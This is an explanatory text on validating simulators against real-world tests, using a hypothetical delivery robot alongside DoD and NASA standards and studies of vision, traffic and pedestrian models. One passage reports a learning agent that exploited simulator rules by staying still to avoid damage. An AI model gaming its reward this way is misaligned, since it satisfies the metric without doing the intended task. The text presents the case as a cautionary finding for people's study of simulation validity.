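The company can run its chosen scenarios a million times in the simulator, but the results will describe real pavements only if the simulated robot sees, decides and brakes much as the real one does. Engineers therefore run both under the same conditions and compare them. Two American agencies have written detailed rules for this. The Department of Defense's manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) applies when simulation replaces live data in the operational and live-fire tests of military systems. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) covers every kind of simulation the agency uses. NASA wrote the first version partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident.

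### What to compare

The engineers first choose response variables, the quantities they will measure in both the simulator and the real world. Collisions are too rare to be a useful choice for the delivery robot. Even if the robot hit 1 person in 1,000, ten times the claimed limit, it would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 live encounters without a collision. Those encounters would also be experiments on pedestrians. The company can instead put a dummy on a test track and compare quantities that every run produces: the distance at which the robot detects the dummy, the delay before it brakes, its stopping distance and the gap that remains. But a simulator may reproduce each of these well on average and still miss the rare combination that ends in a collision.

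DoD wants live data to be directly comparable with the simulated runs. If the real robot stops on wet leaves at two metres per second with a full load, the simulated robot should stop under the same conditions. Engineers then analyse the difference within each pair of stops, which removes much of the variation caused by the leaves, the speed and the load. Because the robot is adaptive, they also have to copy its software and current braking margin into the simulator so that both runs test the same robot.

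Engineers can't order the weather, so they have to measure it, and a poor measurement can make a good simulator look bad. In the simplest physics, a robot that brakes as hard as the paving allows stops in a distance of

*d = v² / (2μg)*

where *v* is its speed, *μ* is the grip of the paving and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At three metres per second and a grip of 0.3, the distance is 1.5 metres. If the engineers know the grip only to within 0.1, it could be anything from 1.1 to 2.3 metres, and a perfect simulator could appear to be wrong by 0.8 metres.

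The department also asks engineers to describe the conditions they will not vary, if those could strongly affect the results. If every test uses new tyres, for example, the council should know that the comparison does not cover worn ones.

### How much error to accept

Both agencies make engineers set acceptance criteria, and DoD wants them to do so at the beginning. Neither gives a number, because the acceptable error depends on the decision. Suppose the company will use its simulator only while the robot keeps a braking margin of at least one metre, and decides that an average error of up to 0.5 metres in stopping distance would leave enough room. It would need a stricter limit if the robot shortened its margin.

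The company can check its choice by adding the error on purpose. Its engineers lengthen every simulated stopping distance by 0.5 metres and run the scenarios again. If the collision rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 per 10,000 encounters, the claim still holds with an error of that size. If it rises to 3, they need a more accurate simulator or a weaker claim.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

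Engineers often compare a simulator with reality by testing for a statistically significant difference. They assume there is no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. If they find none, the simulator may be accurate, or they may have run too few trials to detect a difference.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Engineers assume that the simulator is wrong by at least the acceptable error, then look for evidence that it is closer than that. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the average difference. If the whole interval lies within the acceptable error on either side of zero, they have shown equivalence. They use 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each direction of error, and each allows a 5% chance of a false pass.

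Suppose the acceptable error in stopping distance is 0.5 metres. The real robot takes on average 0.3 metres more to stop than the simulated one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. The confidence interval for the average difference is 0.3 ± *t* × 0.8/√*n* metres, where *n* is the number of pairs of real and simulated stops and *t* is a multiplier from a standard table.

| | 20 pairs | 80 pairs |
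|---|---|---|
| 95% interval, for the difference test | −0.07 to 0.67 m | 0.12 to 0.48 m |
| Have they shown a difference? | No, the interval includes zero | Yes |
| 90% interval, for the equivalence test | −0.01 to 0.61 m | 0.15 to 0.45 m |
| Have they shown equivalence? | No, the interval goes past 0.5 m | Yes |

With 20 pairs, the company can't tell whether the simulator is right on average or stops the robot 0.6 metres too early. A company that tested only for a difference would report none and might call the simulator valid. With 80 pairs, the company can detect an error in the simulator but can also show that the simulator is accurate enough.

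Relying on the difference test also rewards companies for testing fewer pairs. With five pairs and the same spread, the average error could reach 0.99 metres before the test detected it.

DoD requires engineers to justify the number of trials in advance, for example with a power analysis, which calculates the smallest sample likely to give a clear answer. For an equivalence test, that number depends heavily on how close the true error is to the limit. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, the company needs about two dozen pairs if the simulator's true average error is zero, about 100 if it is 0.3 metres, and about 400 if it is 0.4 metres. Improving the simulator may cost less than running enough trials to show that a mediocre one is barely acceptable.

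NASA lets each project choose its exact criterion but requires at least that the uncertainty intervals around the simulated and real averages overlap. This minimum has the same weakness as the difference test, because a simulator that passes on poor data can fail when the data improve. Suppose the simulated average is 2.0 metres and the real one is 2.3, each uncertain by 0.2. The intervals overlap, so the simulator passes. If more trials reduce each uncertainty to 0.1 and the averages stay the same, the intervals no longer overlap and the simulator fails. A project can avoid this by adding a limit on the error itself.

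Showing that the averages are equivalent isn't enough to support a claim about collisions. With the figures above, and assuming the differences follow a bell curve, about 56% of individual pairs differ by more than 0.5 metres. Some of this scatter isn't simulator error, because a real robot never stops at exactly the same point twice. If real and simulated stops each varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.57 metres, that variation alone would give the differences a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. But collisions happen on the longest stops, so the company should also check that the simulator produces long stops about as often as they occur in reality. This takes many more trials than comparing averages.

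### Data for fitting and data for checking

After finding that real stops are 0.3 metres longer, the engineers could reduce the grip in the simulator until the averages match. They could not then use the same 80 stops to show that the simulator is accurate. DoD forbids validating a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it. With enough adjustable settings, engineers can make almost any model reproduce the data they fit it to, including the random variation.

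A recent drone experiment shows how closely a simulated flight can appear to match a real one. In *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a thesis from the Università della Svizzera italiana, MazraehKhatiri (2026) reproduced in simulation a real drone's autonomous flight around a cargo container in an empty car park. A search program placed an obstacle in the simulator, flew the simulated drone past it and compared its path with the real one, then moved, resized or rotated the obstacle and tried again. The program ran this search ten times from each of two starting arrangements.

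The Fréchet distance between the paths is roughly the largest separation between two travellers who follow them at the best-matched speeds. For the first starting arrangement, the search reduced this distance from 6.87 metres to 1.14. A second measure, dynamic time warping, lines the paths up point by point and adds the separations. It fell from 383.5 to 63.15, while runs of the simulator with identical settings differed by 58.5. The fit was therefore about as close as the simulator's randomness allowed.

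The ten searches ended with different obstacles that fitted about equally well, so a close match did not identify the real surroundings. The obstacle may also have compensated for other errors in the simulation. If the simulated drone turned too sharply, for example, a slightly larger obstacle could have corrected its path. MazraehKhatiri wanted a realistic starting point for generating harder tests, and a close fit may be enough for that. To validate the fitted simulation, engineers would have to use it to predict a second flight, on another route, that the search had not used.

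In the defence manual's procedure, engineers predict the result of each live test, compare the prediction with what happens and then refine the simulator. Trials used to refine the simulator can no longer count as evidence for it, so each refinement leaves less data for validation. An adaptive robot will therefore need many trials if the simulator must be fitted again after each retuning.

### Where the result holds

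A successful comparison supports the simulator only for conditions like those tested. NASA's term for the region that encloses all the successful comparisons is the "domain of validation". If the simulator matched real stops from one and two metres per second, a stop from 1.5 is inside the domain and a stop from three is outside it.

With many factors, such a region can be very small. Suppose ten factors vary continuously, and the engineers start from average conditions and test the two extremes of each factor in turn. Joining up all the tested points encloses only about one part in 3.6 million (1/10!) of the full range of combinations. The engineers could enclose the whole range by testing all 1,024 combinations of extremes, but none of those tests would be in the middle. Paving might be slipperiest when slightly damp, and tests on dry and soaked paving would not reveal this.

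DoD tells engineers to collect live data in a way that minimises extrapolation. Where they have no live data, they can examine how sensitive the results are to each input, compare the simulator with a more detailed one or ask experts to review it. They may also extrapolate with a physical law. For example, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so tests at one and two metres per second can help engineers estimate the distance at three, provided that the tyres grip in the same way. The lack of live data may prevent the authority from accrediting the simulation for those conditions.

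When live data are scarce, the company can also validate the simulator in parts. It might test the brakes on a rig, the tyres on samples of paving and the camera in a laboratory. The manual requires checks of the connections as well as the parts, because tests of the parts alone can't show how their errors combine. If errors in the detection delay, the brakes and the grip each add 0.2 metres to the stopping distance, the total error is 0.6 metres, even though each part may look acceptable. If the three errors are random and independent, they will typically combine to only about 0.35 metres.

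NASA grades how far a validation has got:

| Level | What the simulation agrees with | Conditions compared | Outputs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in its operating environment | The whole range of operation | All |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment | A significant part of the range | All important ones |
| 2 | A similar system | Some points within the range | At least some important ones |
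| 1 | No measurements needed, but the conceptual model is sound | None | None |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | None | None |

For levels 2 to 4, a more detailed simulation that has itself reached that level can replace the measurements. The delivery robot's simulator might reach level 3 with a good test track, but to reach level 4 it would need live data from the city's pavements or a better simulator validated against such data. The standard does not require a particular level, so projects set their own thresholds and report any shortfall.

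The two agencies also differ on what to do outside the validated range. NASA lets engineers use the simulation there if they attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much and with what likely consequences. NASA (2026) has released a draft of a revised companion handbook that adds an appendix on statements of use. The defence manual is stricter, since a simulation can be left without approval for use outside the range. A warning may work for engineers who read the whole report, but it is less useful to a council that sees only the final collision rate. An adaptive robot could also cross a limit after the council has seen that rate.

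### Metamodels and uncertainty

A live trial rarely takes place under exactly the conditions of an existing simulator run. If each run takes seconds, engineers can simply run the simulator again with the measured conditions. If it takes hours, or if they know the conditions only roughly and need thousands of runs, a metamodel helps. They might proceed as follows:

1. They run the simulator under 200 combinations of conditions, spread evenly over the range.
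2. They fit a metamodel to the results. A common type, the Gaussian process, gives a prediction for any combination in between, with a margin of error that widens away from the 200 runs.
3. They enter the measured conditions of each live trial into the metamodel and compare its prediction with the real stop.
4. They examine whether the differences depend on anything, such as the temperature. If they do, one average error for all conditions would be misleading.

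With 20 live trials, step 4 can reveal only large patterns, but it may show where to hold the next five trials. DoD allows metamodels for studying results across the operating conditions and for estimating uncertainty. A metamodel's smooth surface can look complete and hide how few real measurements there are. Because the metamodel describes the simulator, 10,000 more simulator runs would add no information about real paving. If the metamodel's result may differ from the simulator's by 0.1 metres, the engineers should allow for this by reducing the acceptable error in the comparison from 0.5 metres to 0.4.

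Metamodels take little computing time, so engineers can also use them to estimate how uncertain inputs affect the result. They draw thousands of plausible values for the grip, calculate a stopping distance for each and report the spread. The manual separates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which does not. In the worked example, going from 20 to 80 pairs halves the uncertainty about the average error. But if a badly calibrated sensor overstates every real stopping distance by 10 centimetres, more pairs will not correct the error. NASA's standard instead distinguishes natural variation in the system from lack of knowledge about it. The 0.8-metre scatter is at least partly natural variation, which would remain even if the company knew the average error exactly.

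NASA allows the uncertainty in results to be reported as a number, a description in words or a plain statement that there is no estimate. DoD insists on numbers even where there are no live data to compare with, and suggests rough calculations if necessary. A rough calculation can catch gross errors, such as a simulator giving 15 metres where the formula above gives 1.5. But a number without data behind it may look more reliable than it is, and then it would be more honest to say that there is no estimate.

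### Errors in what the robot sees

Engineers validated simulations long before machines made their own decisions, and much of that experience applies to simulating a robot's brakes and tyres. Simulated sensors are harder to validate, because a tiny error in the sensor data can change the robot's decision. Suppose the robot brakes when its vision software is at least 50% confident that it sees a person. If a real image gives 52% and the simulated copy gives 48%, the real robot brakes and the simulated one drives on, even though a human might not be able to tell the images apart. If the simulated robot is moving at three metres per second and detects the person a fifth of a second later, it has travelled another 0.6 metres, which is more than the acceptable error.

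After that moment the two robots are in different places and receive different images, so engineers can no longer compare their runs frame by frame. Replaying recorded images to the software avoids this problem, but a replay can't show what the robot would have seen if it had acted differently. Both kinds of test are useful, and so is comparing the final gaps.

How simulated images affect the system's decisions matters more than whether they look real. A cartoon-like pedestrian may be good enough if the vision software detects it at the same distance as a real one. Tests with photorealistic images may give misleading results if the images lack the sensor noise that confuses the software on a real street.

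Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured the effect on vision software in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024). They tested two widely used neural networks that find vehicles in images, one small and one large. They filmed a road junction in Eindhoven in four combinations of light and weather and labelled the vehicles in 60 frames of each film. They then rebuilt the junction in a game engine and generated 1,000 images for each combination, with cars and trucks placed at random along the lanes. They scored the networks by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a network finds and classifies vehicles correctly.

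| Network and images | Dry day | Rainy day | Dry night | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, real images | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Small network, simulated images | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Large network, real images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Large network, simulated images | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Both networks scored lower in simulation than in reality in all four conditions, and every difference was statistically significant. The most serious error was in how the scores changed between conditions. For the small network, darkness lowered the real score by 0.03 and the simulated one by 0.19. Adding rain at night lowered the real score by a further 0.11 but slightly raised the simulated one. Under NASA's standard, validation includes checking that the simulation responds to a change in conditions as the real system does.

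Real and simulated scores can match closely for different reasons. On a rainy night, the large network's two scores were only 0.02 apart, so someone who checked only that condition would probably accept the simulation. But most of the real drop from daylight came from the rain, while all of the simulated drop came from the darkness. A company that used the simulated images to decide what to fix would have worked on the wrong problem. According to Fokkinga and colleagues, the rain scenes looked realistic to people.

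These figures do not directly measure danger. The networks often missed distant cars in the simulated night, but detecting a distant car a little late is usually safe for a robot. The simulation also contained a larger share of trucks, which the networks often missed or misclassified as cars. When the researchers counted only cars, the real and simulated scores were closer, though most of the differences remained significant.

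They also used five filmed drives from the German city of Karlsruhe, which other researchers had already recreated virtually, frame by frame. In a crowded street scene, human labellers had marked 2,898 vehicles in the real film, while software had marked 5,327 in the virtual copy, including many that were almost hidden. When a network found a half-hidden car in the real film, the scoring often counted it as a mistake because nobody had labelled the car. The large network scored 0.75 on the real street and 0.63 on the virtual one, and the gap reflects differences in labelling as well as in images. Engineers therefore have to check the referent, in this case the real film and its labels, as carefully as the simulator.

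The drives also show how a difference test can be too strict. On a forest road, the large network scored 0.86 on the real images and 0.88 on the virtual ones. In another scene, it scored 0.50 on both after rounding. The frame-by-frame test found a significant difference in both cases, because hundreds of frames made tiny differences detectable. At face value, both scenes would have passed an equivalence test with an acceptable error of 0.05. But that result would overstate the evidence, because neighbouring frames show mostly the same cars and are not independent trials.

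The reality gap also depends on the software. In a busy junction scene, the small network's scores on real and simulated frames differed significantly, but the large network's did not, at least when the researchers compared the two sets of frames without pairing them. *Analysis of Point Cloud Domain Gap Effects for 3D Object Detection Evaluation* (2024), from the Spanish research centre Vicomtech, reports a similar result for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The researchers there trained several kinds of neural network on real lidar data and tested them on data from the CARLA driving simulator, and the mismatch affected some kinds more than others. So the company would have to measure the gap again whenever the delivery robot's vision software retrained itself.

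Fokkinga and colleagues wanted to validate a simulation without a large set of labelled real images, since avoiding that work is a main reason to simulate. They compared how the networks' confidence varied with distance in real and simulated images, which needs no labels. The patterns mostly differed, but they could not tell from this whether the simulation was good enough for testing, and they concluded that nobody had yet found a method that works without real datasets. They saw more promise in using simulation to find conditions that are probably difficult, then collecting real data in those conditions. Even this may require caution, because their simulation of night scenes made darkness look like the main difficulty.

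Engineers at the US Army Engineer Research and Development Center (ERDC) are more confident. In *Modeling and Simulation of Autonomous Vehicular Systems at ERDC*, Song, Gates and Fairley (2025) describe how they validate a simulation laboratory for self-driving military vehicles, first the components and then the whole system, for several types of mission. They hold that a model properly validated in normal cases can be extended to rain, fog and dust. Validating the components before the whole system does not by itself justify that extrapolation. Fog scatters light and laser pulses, which hardly happens in clear air, so clear-weather tests can't show whether the simulator handles the scattering correctly. Checking the fog model against measurements in real fog would make the extension much more convincing. The Eindhoven results are a reason to ask for such measurements, because that simulation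 was much less accurate at night than by day.

### Attaching a validity range to each model

A simulator usually combines many models from different suppliers, with different limits. The people who run it may not know, for example, that the brake model is valid only up to two metres per second. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching a formal contract to each model so that a program can check such limits. The idea is close to Zeigler's experimental frames, which specify the conditions of an experiment.

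A contract has two parts, an assumption *A* about the conditions and a guarantee *G* about the accuracy. For the robot's brake model, the assumption might be that the speed is at most two metres per second and the grip is between 0.3 and 0.8, and the guarantee might be that the predicted stopping distance is correct to within 0.2 metres. Each test case also has a contract. Its assumption lists the conditions that will occur in the test, and its guarantee states the accuracy the test needs.

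The program combines the contracts of the chosen models and compares the result with the test's contract. It accepts the set of models if

*A*(models) ⊇ *A*(test) and *G*(models) ⊆ *G*(test).

The models must work in every condition of the test and be at least as accurate as the test requires. The brake model would qualify for a test at 1.5 metres per second on a grip of 0.4 that needs stopping distances correct to within 0.3 metres, but not for the same test at three metres per second, and the program would then have to find another brake model. Where several models qualify, the engineers can choose the one that needs the least computing. They don't need to see inside the models, so a supplier can keep its code secret.

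Conditions can also change during a run. The robot may start within the brake model's range, then leave it by speeding up to 2.2 metres per second on a slope. Braun and colleagues would derive monitors from the contracts to detect this during the simulation. The engineers could then repeat the run with a better model. Discarding the original run would be riskier, since the robot is most likely to leave the range in the dangerous runs that interest them.

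The contracts are reliable only if the measurements behind them are. Someone still has to establish that the brake model is accurate to 0.2 metres throughout its stated range, and a range with ten or more factors is hard to test or even describe. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that models can affect each other when joined, so a set of individually valid models may still give invalid results.

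For an adaptive robot, the contract could include the robot's own settings. The company might state that its simulator is accurate enough while the braking margin is between one and two metres, and have the robot report when the margin falls below one metre. This works when the robot adjusts a single number. But if it retrains the network that recognises pedestrians, millions of weights change at once, and nobody knows how to state the range of weights for which a simulated camera remains accurate enough.

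## Checking the simulated people, opponents and other agents

A simulator that models the delivery robot's brakes, tyres and cameras accurately will still give the wrong collision rate if its pedestrians behave unrealistically. Their actions come from a behaviour model, the part of a simulation that determines what a simulated person, opponent or vehicle does. The same robot could fail with a behaviour model that makes every pedestrian walk straight ahead at a constant speed, and pass with one that lets them hesitate, speed up or step back.

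### Why behaviour is harder to check than physics

If a real pedestrian steps left and the simulated one steps right, the model may still be fine, because the same person might have stepped right on another day. Engineers therefore can't treat every such difference as an error, as they can when a simulated robot stops half a metre short of where the real one stops. They have to compare ranges of behaviour, which requires many observations of people in much the same situation.

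Much of the early work on this problem concerned simulated soldiers. Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004), in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, list five causes of the difficulty:

- Human thinking is non-linear, so a small change in the situation can produce a large change in behaviour. A pedestrian might walk on calmly when the robot is three metres away and jump back when it is slightly closer.
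- So many variables depend on each other that nobody can examine all their interactions.
- The available measures of accuracy are inadequate.
- Engineers lack a full set of data on the surroundings with which to run the models.
- There is no standard method for validating models of human thinking.

Goerger, in *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations*, says that many models of human behavior choose partly at random, which makes runs hard to repeat. Watching what a model does also gives little assurance about how it will behave in untested situations. A physical law can help predict how brakes will behave in such situations, but no such law covers pedestrians. Goerger therefore wants experts to inspect how a model reaches its decisions as well as what it does. Inspecting the decision process is possible for a list of rules but very difficult for a neural network.

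### Whether simulated agents should learn

Real pedestrians learn from experience, so the company might want its simulated ones to learn too. Military engineers have long discussed the same idea for simulated enemies. *Benefits and Consequences of Automated Learning in Computer Generated Forces Systems* (Petty, 2003) collects the arguments that learning would make the enemies more realistic, let them adjust to new weapons and reduce the work of writing their behaviour by hand. Petty is sceptical, though, and argues that the value of learning depends on what the enemy learns and what the simulation is for.

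A simulated enemy may learn better tactics that still follow its army's doctrine, tactics that break the doctrine but are still plausibly human, or behaviour that no human would show, which Petty calls "Martian". Even the first outcome can cause problems. If the enemy learns that hasty attacks fail, an instructor can no longer use it to give trainees practice against them. An analyst comparing two weapons can't tell whether the second did better on its merits or because the enemy changed between runs. Learning is more welcome in open-ended experiments, where people are looking for new ideas, but an agent may still learn to exploit quirks of the simulator. In Petty's early work, a simulated robot meant to explore hostile terrain learned to avoid damage by staying still for as long as the rules allowed.

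Engineers can avoid some of these problems by training the agents first and then freezing them. The company could use frozen pedestrians to compare two versions of the robot's software, since both would face the same simulated people. Freezing does not make the pedestrians behave more like real people, though, and they may still behave differently in another simulator. In *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, Van Oijen and Toubman (2021) warn that a learned agent can overfit to the simulator that trained it, so that slight differences in sensors or physics change its behaviour. They also checked the websites of nine military simulation packages and found no mention of machine learning.

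### Asking experts

The usual way to check a behaviour model is face validation, in which experts watch the model run and judge whether its behaviour is reasonable. This needs little data. Experts quickly notice obvious errors, such as pedestrians walking through each other, but their subtler judgements are less reliable.

Goerger and colleagues tested how experts judge simulated soldiers. They asked 182 infantry officers with experience of urban warfare to watch simulated soldiers fight in a computer copy of a training village and answer 159 questions about how well the soldiers carried out their tasks. The researchers told some officers that the movements on the screen came from real soldiers, and gave different groups different rating scales. All six groups watched the same behaviour, but their average scores for the soldiers' skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The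 officers' answers were inconsistent with one another on 50 of the 159 questions.

By the researchers' definitions, 97 of the officers (53%) showed at least one of four biases. The most common, found in 30% of officers, was giving an overall verdict that did not follow from their own detailed scores. Sixteen percent kept to a first impression even after the soldiers had done a task badly. The researchers also counted 13% as biased because they gave no definite answer to at least a fifth of the questions. But one of these officers answered only 16 questions because he thought the simulation did not show enough to judge the rest, which may have been a sensible response.

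Campbell and Bolton (2005), in *Validating Human Behavior Representations*, consider face validity the weakest form of validity. To make it more useful, they suggest that all the experts follow the same written procedure and judge the model independently before comparing results, and that some of them have had no part in building it. Experts can then identify specific faults to correct, but their approval isn't enough to validate the model.

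Expert review alone also lacks a baseline. A Turing-style test supplies one by showing judges both human and simulated behaviour and asking them to tell the two apart or choose the more realistic. The result depends on the quality of the human examples and the judges. *GATSim* (2025) simulates city travel using travellers controlled by language models. Its developers asked five people to say what they would do in 10 travel situations each, then had another language model judge whether the human or simulated answer was more realistic in each of the 50 cases. The five people were playing roles, so their answers may differ from what they would do on a real journey. Records of actual journeys would be a much better basis for comparison.

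Even with real people and good judges, a Turing-style test can miss errors in how often things happen. Each simulated pedestrian may look natural even if the group steps in front of the robot half as often as real people do. The judges would see nothing wrong, but the simulated collision rate would be much too low.

### An experiment with fighter pilots

In *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Toubman (2020) assessed whether enemy aircraft with machine-learned behaviour were good enough for training fighter pilots. The assessment combined expert review with a statistical test and a baseline of four behaviour models that professionals had written by hand. Each handwritten model controlled a team of four enemy aircraft, and each team started from a different formation.

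Toubman produced a learned counterpart for each hand-written model using dynamic scripting, a method that selects rules from a library and gives more weight to those that help to win. The library contained pieces of the hand-written models and variants of those pieces, such as a left turn instead of a right. Each learning team fought 40 simulated battles against one enemy formation and 40 against another, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

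The first learned scripts could be quite effective in automated runs, but they looked erratic. An aircraft attacking one opponent while under attack from another would switch back and forth between attack and defence as the two opponents moved slightly. Toubman judged this unacceptable for training people, although a record of wins and losses would not have revealed it. The solution was to change the algorithm to produce finite-state machines, the format of the hand-written models.

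Sixteen active-duty Dutch F-16 pilots, and one former pilot who replaced a participant partway through, then flew against both kinds of enemy in a simulator. They flew in teams of four and met the enemies in random order, without knowing which behaviour a machine had learned. Five other F-16 pilots, all qualified weapons instructors, rated recordings of the fights. They did not have time to rate all 33 recordings, so Toubman used 16 from two teams that had faced all eight enemies and assigned ten to each rater.

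The raters scored nine statements from 1 to 5. The scale ran from "never" to "always" for the first eight and from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" for the last. Toubman used equivalence tests to check whether the average scores for the two kinds of enemy differed by less than a set margin, and ordinary difference tests where those tests did not show equivalence.

| What the enemy aircraft did | Hand-written | Learned | Result |
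|---|---|---|---|
| Forced the pilots to change their tactical plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | Equivalent |
| Forced the pilots to change how they used their missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | Equivalent |
| Came close enough to affect the pilots' tactics | 3.18 | 3.92 | Different |
| Threatened the pilots when they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | Undecided |
| Responded to the pilots' positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | Equivalent |
| Responded to the zone the pilots' missiles could reach | 2.75 | 3.33 | Different |
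| Flew in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | Equivalent |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent |
| Tested the pilots' tactical skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent |

Six of the nine items were equivalent. The learned enemies scored higher on the two that differed. Toubman found this encouraging because it suggested that they were more challenging opponents, but a more challenging opponent may be less realistic. One rater commented that some manoeuvres, which came from the learned models, were interesting for training but unrealistic because they brought no direct tactical advantage. Toubman concluded that the learned models were valid for training "to a moderate extent".

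The count of six equivalent items depends heavily on the margin. Toubman had no regulator or earlier study to supply one, so he used a formula to calculate a separate margin for each item from its ratings. The margins ranged from 0.59 to 1.00 points, and the more an item's ratings varied, the larger the difference that counted as equivalent. Based on the published confidence intervals, only three items would be equivalent with a fixed margin of half a point, and eight with a margin of one point. An instructor could have set the margin beforehand by deciding how large a difference would matter to a trainee.

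There were also only five raters, and they agreed moderately. The reliability of their average rating was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.77), which implies a reliability of only about 0.27 for a single rater. Several raters found the item on physically realistic flight unclear or felt unable to judge it, and it received the fewest answers. The tests also treated the 42 to 52 ratings of each item as independent, although they came from five people watching two teams, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

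Finally, the baseline was only partly validated. Toubman assumed that the hand-written models were valid to some extent because professionals had developed them in the normal way. The raters gave them 2.86 for intelligence, just below "sometimes". The experiment therefore supports the claim that the learned enemies were about as suitable as the hand-written ones, but it can't show that either kind fought like a real enemy. The two kinds were also bound to be somewhat similar, because the learned models consisted of pieces of the hand-written ones. The robot company would face the same limit if it validated new simulated pedestrians against old ones that nobody had compared with real pedestrians.

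### Comparing agents with recordings

Engineers can check simulated agents directly against recordings of real people or traffic. They can start a simulation from a recorded scene and measure how closely the simulated agents follow what the real ones did next. They should set aside some recordings for this check and not use them to build or tune the agents.

Simulated agents are hard to check against recordings because the system under test affects how the agents around it behave. Suppose a recording shows a pedestrian walking past a robot that kept to the left. If the new software steers right, the recording can't show what the pedestrian would have done. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes an "evaluation crisis" in this field, because models that predict recorded traffic very accurately can behave unrealistically when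 they have to react.

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 2,636 eight-second traffic scenes. For each scene, they chose a path for the automated vehicle that differed from the recording, for example by changing lanes or slowing down, and that would force others to respond. When they replayed the other vehicles' recorded movements, at least one of them collided with the automated vehicle in 83% of the scenes. They then let six published traffic models control the other vehicles, and counted a collision only if one of those vehicles was at fault.

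| Traffic model | Average distance from recorded path | Collisions per scene when the model also controls the automated vehicle | Collisions per scene when the automated vehicle takes its own path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.08 | 0.15 |

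The three models that followed the recordings most closely had more than ten times as many collisions once they no longer controlled the automated vehicle. MTR would rank last by fit to the recordings, but it collided almost as rarely as the three models with the fewest collisions. It had more near misses than those three.

The increase has more than one cause. A model that controls every vehicle can coordinate them to avoid collisions, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected paths that created conflicts. Their automated vehicle also followed its path regardless of what the others did, while a real one would often brake. More importantly, they had no recordings of how real drivers would have reacted to the new paths, so they could check only whether the simulated reactions were safe, legal and physically possible. Simulated drivers who never made a mistake would get a perfect score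 on these checks. Pedestrians like that would be a serious fault in a simulation of the delivery robot, because they would avoid collisions that the robot's errors would otherwise cause.

### Checking patterns of behaviour

Engineers can also check whether the agents, over many runs, reproduce patterns that researchers have found in people. For example, pedestrians hesitate more in dense traffic, accept shorter gaps between vehicles after a long wait and sometimes step back when a crossing becomes dangerous. This method doesn't require a recording of the same scene.

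Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, tested a simulated pedestrian against ten such patterns. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The pedestrian earned 40 points for crossing the road, lost 120 if a vehicle hit it and lost small amounts for delay, running and near misses. They also gave it human limits. It saw at most two vehicles in each lane, misjudged their distances slightly, reconsidered its action every 0.3 seconds and took about another third of a second to start moving.

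The pedestrian changed its behaviour in the expected direction for the patterns tested. Across 6,000 simulated crossings, the odds that it hesitated rose about 11.7-fold with each step from light to medium to dense traffic. It was also more likely to cross when a vehicle would take longer to reach it, as people had been in an earlier experiment. The agreement is more impressive because the researchers had not programmed a rule for each response.

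But for many of the patterns, they checked only the direction of the effect. In the earlier research they cite, hesitation increases with traffic, so a model whose odds of hesitating only doubled would also have passed. Where they had human data on when people start to cross, the trends matched but the exact times did not, partly because the simulated set-up differed from the experiment. These times matter in a collision test because a pedestrian who sets off half a second early at 1.2 metres per second is 60 centimetres further along when the robot arrives. The model also learned among cars on roads, so the company would need to check it again for robots on pavements.

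Engineers can find out how much these errors matter by changing the model and repeating the test, as with errors in stopping distance. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) tested an automated vehicle this way, with 20 runs per condition using the driving simulator's default pedestrian and 20 using a more human-like one. If the delivery robot's collision rate depended heavily on the choice of pedestrian model, the company would have to find out which model is closer to real people.

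### People simulated by language models

Engineers can simulate a person with a language model by describing the person and the situation in words and asking the model what happens next. The answers are often believable, which makes expert review and Turing-style tests less useful for finding faults. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the methods for validating such agents "nascent". It reports that the agents recurrently drift towards behaving like an average person, and that their behaviour can change with the wording of the instructions or the version of the model. The drift is especially bad for a collision test, because the dangerous encounters often involve unusual people, such as someone running for a bus while looking at a phone. The sensitivity to wording and version means that a company has to keep the model and its instructions fixed, or validate the simulated pedestrians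 again after each update.

One way to check simulated people is to repeat well-established experiments with them as participants. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) presents a platform that rebuilds published studies so that language-model agents can take part. A statistical procedure then compares the effects with those found in people, so researchers don't need to recruit new judges for every agent. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), named after the platform, reports that current agents fall short of human behaviour in specific ways that the tests can identify. A good result would cover only the kinds of behaviour in those experiments, and few of the experiments are likely to involve people encountering a robot on a pavement.

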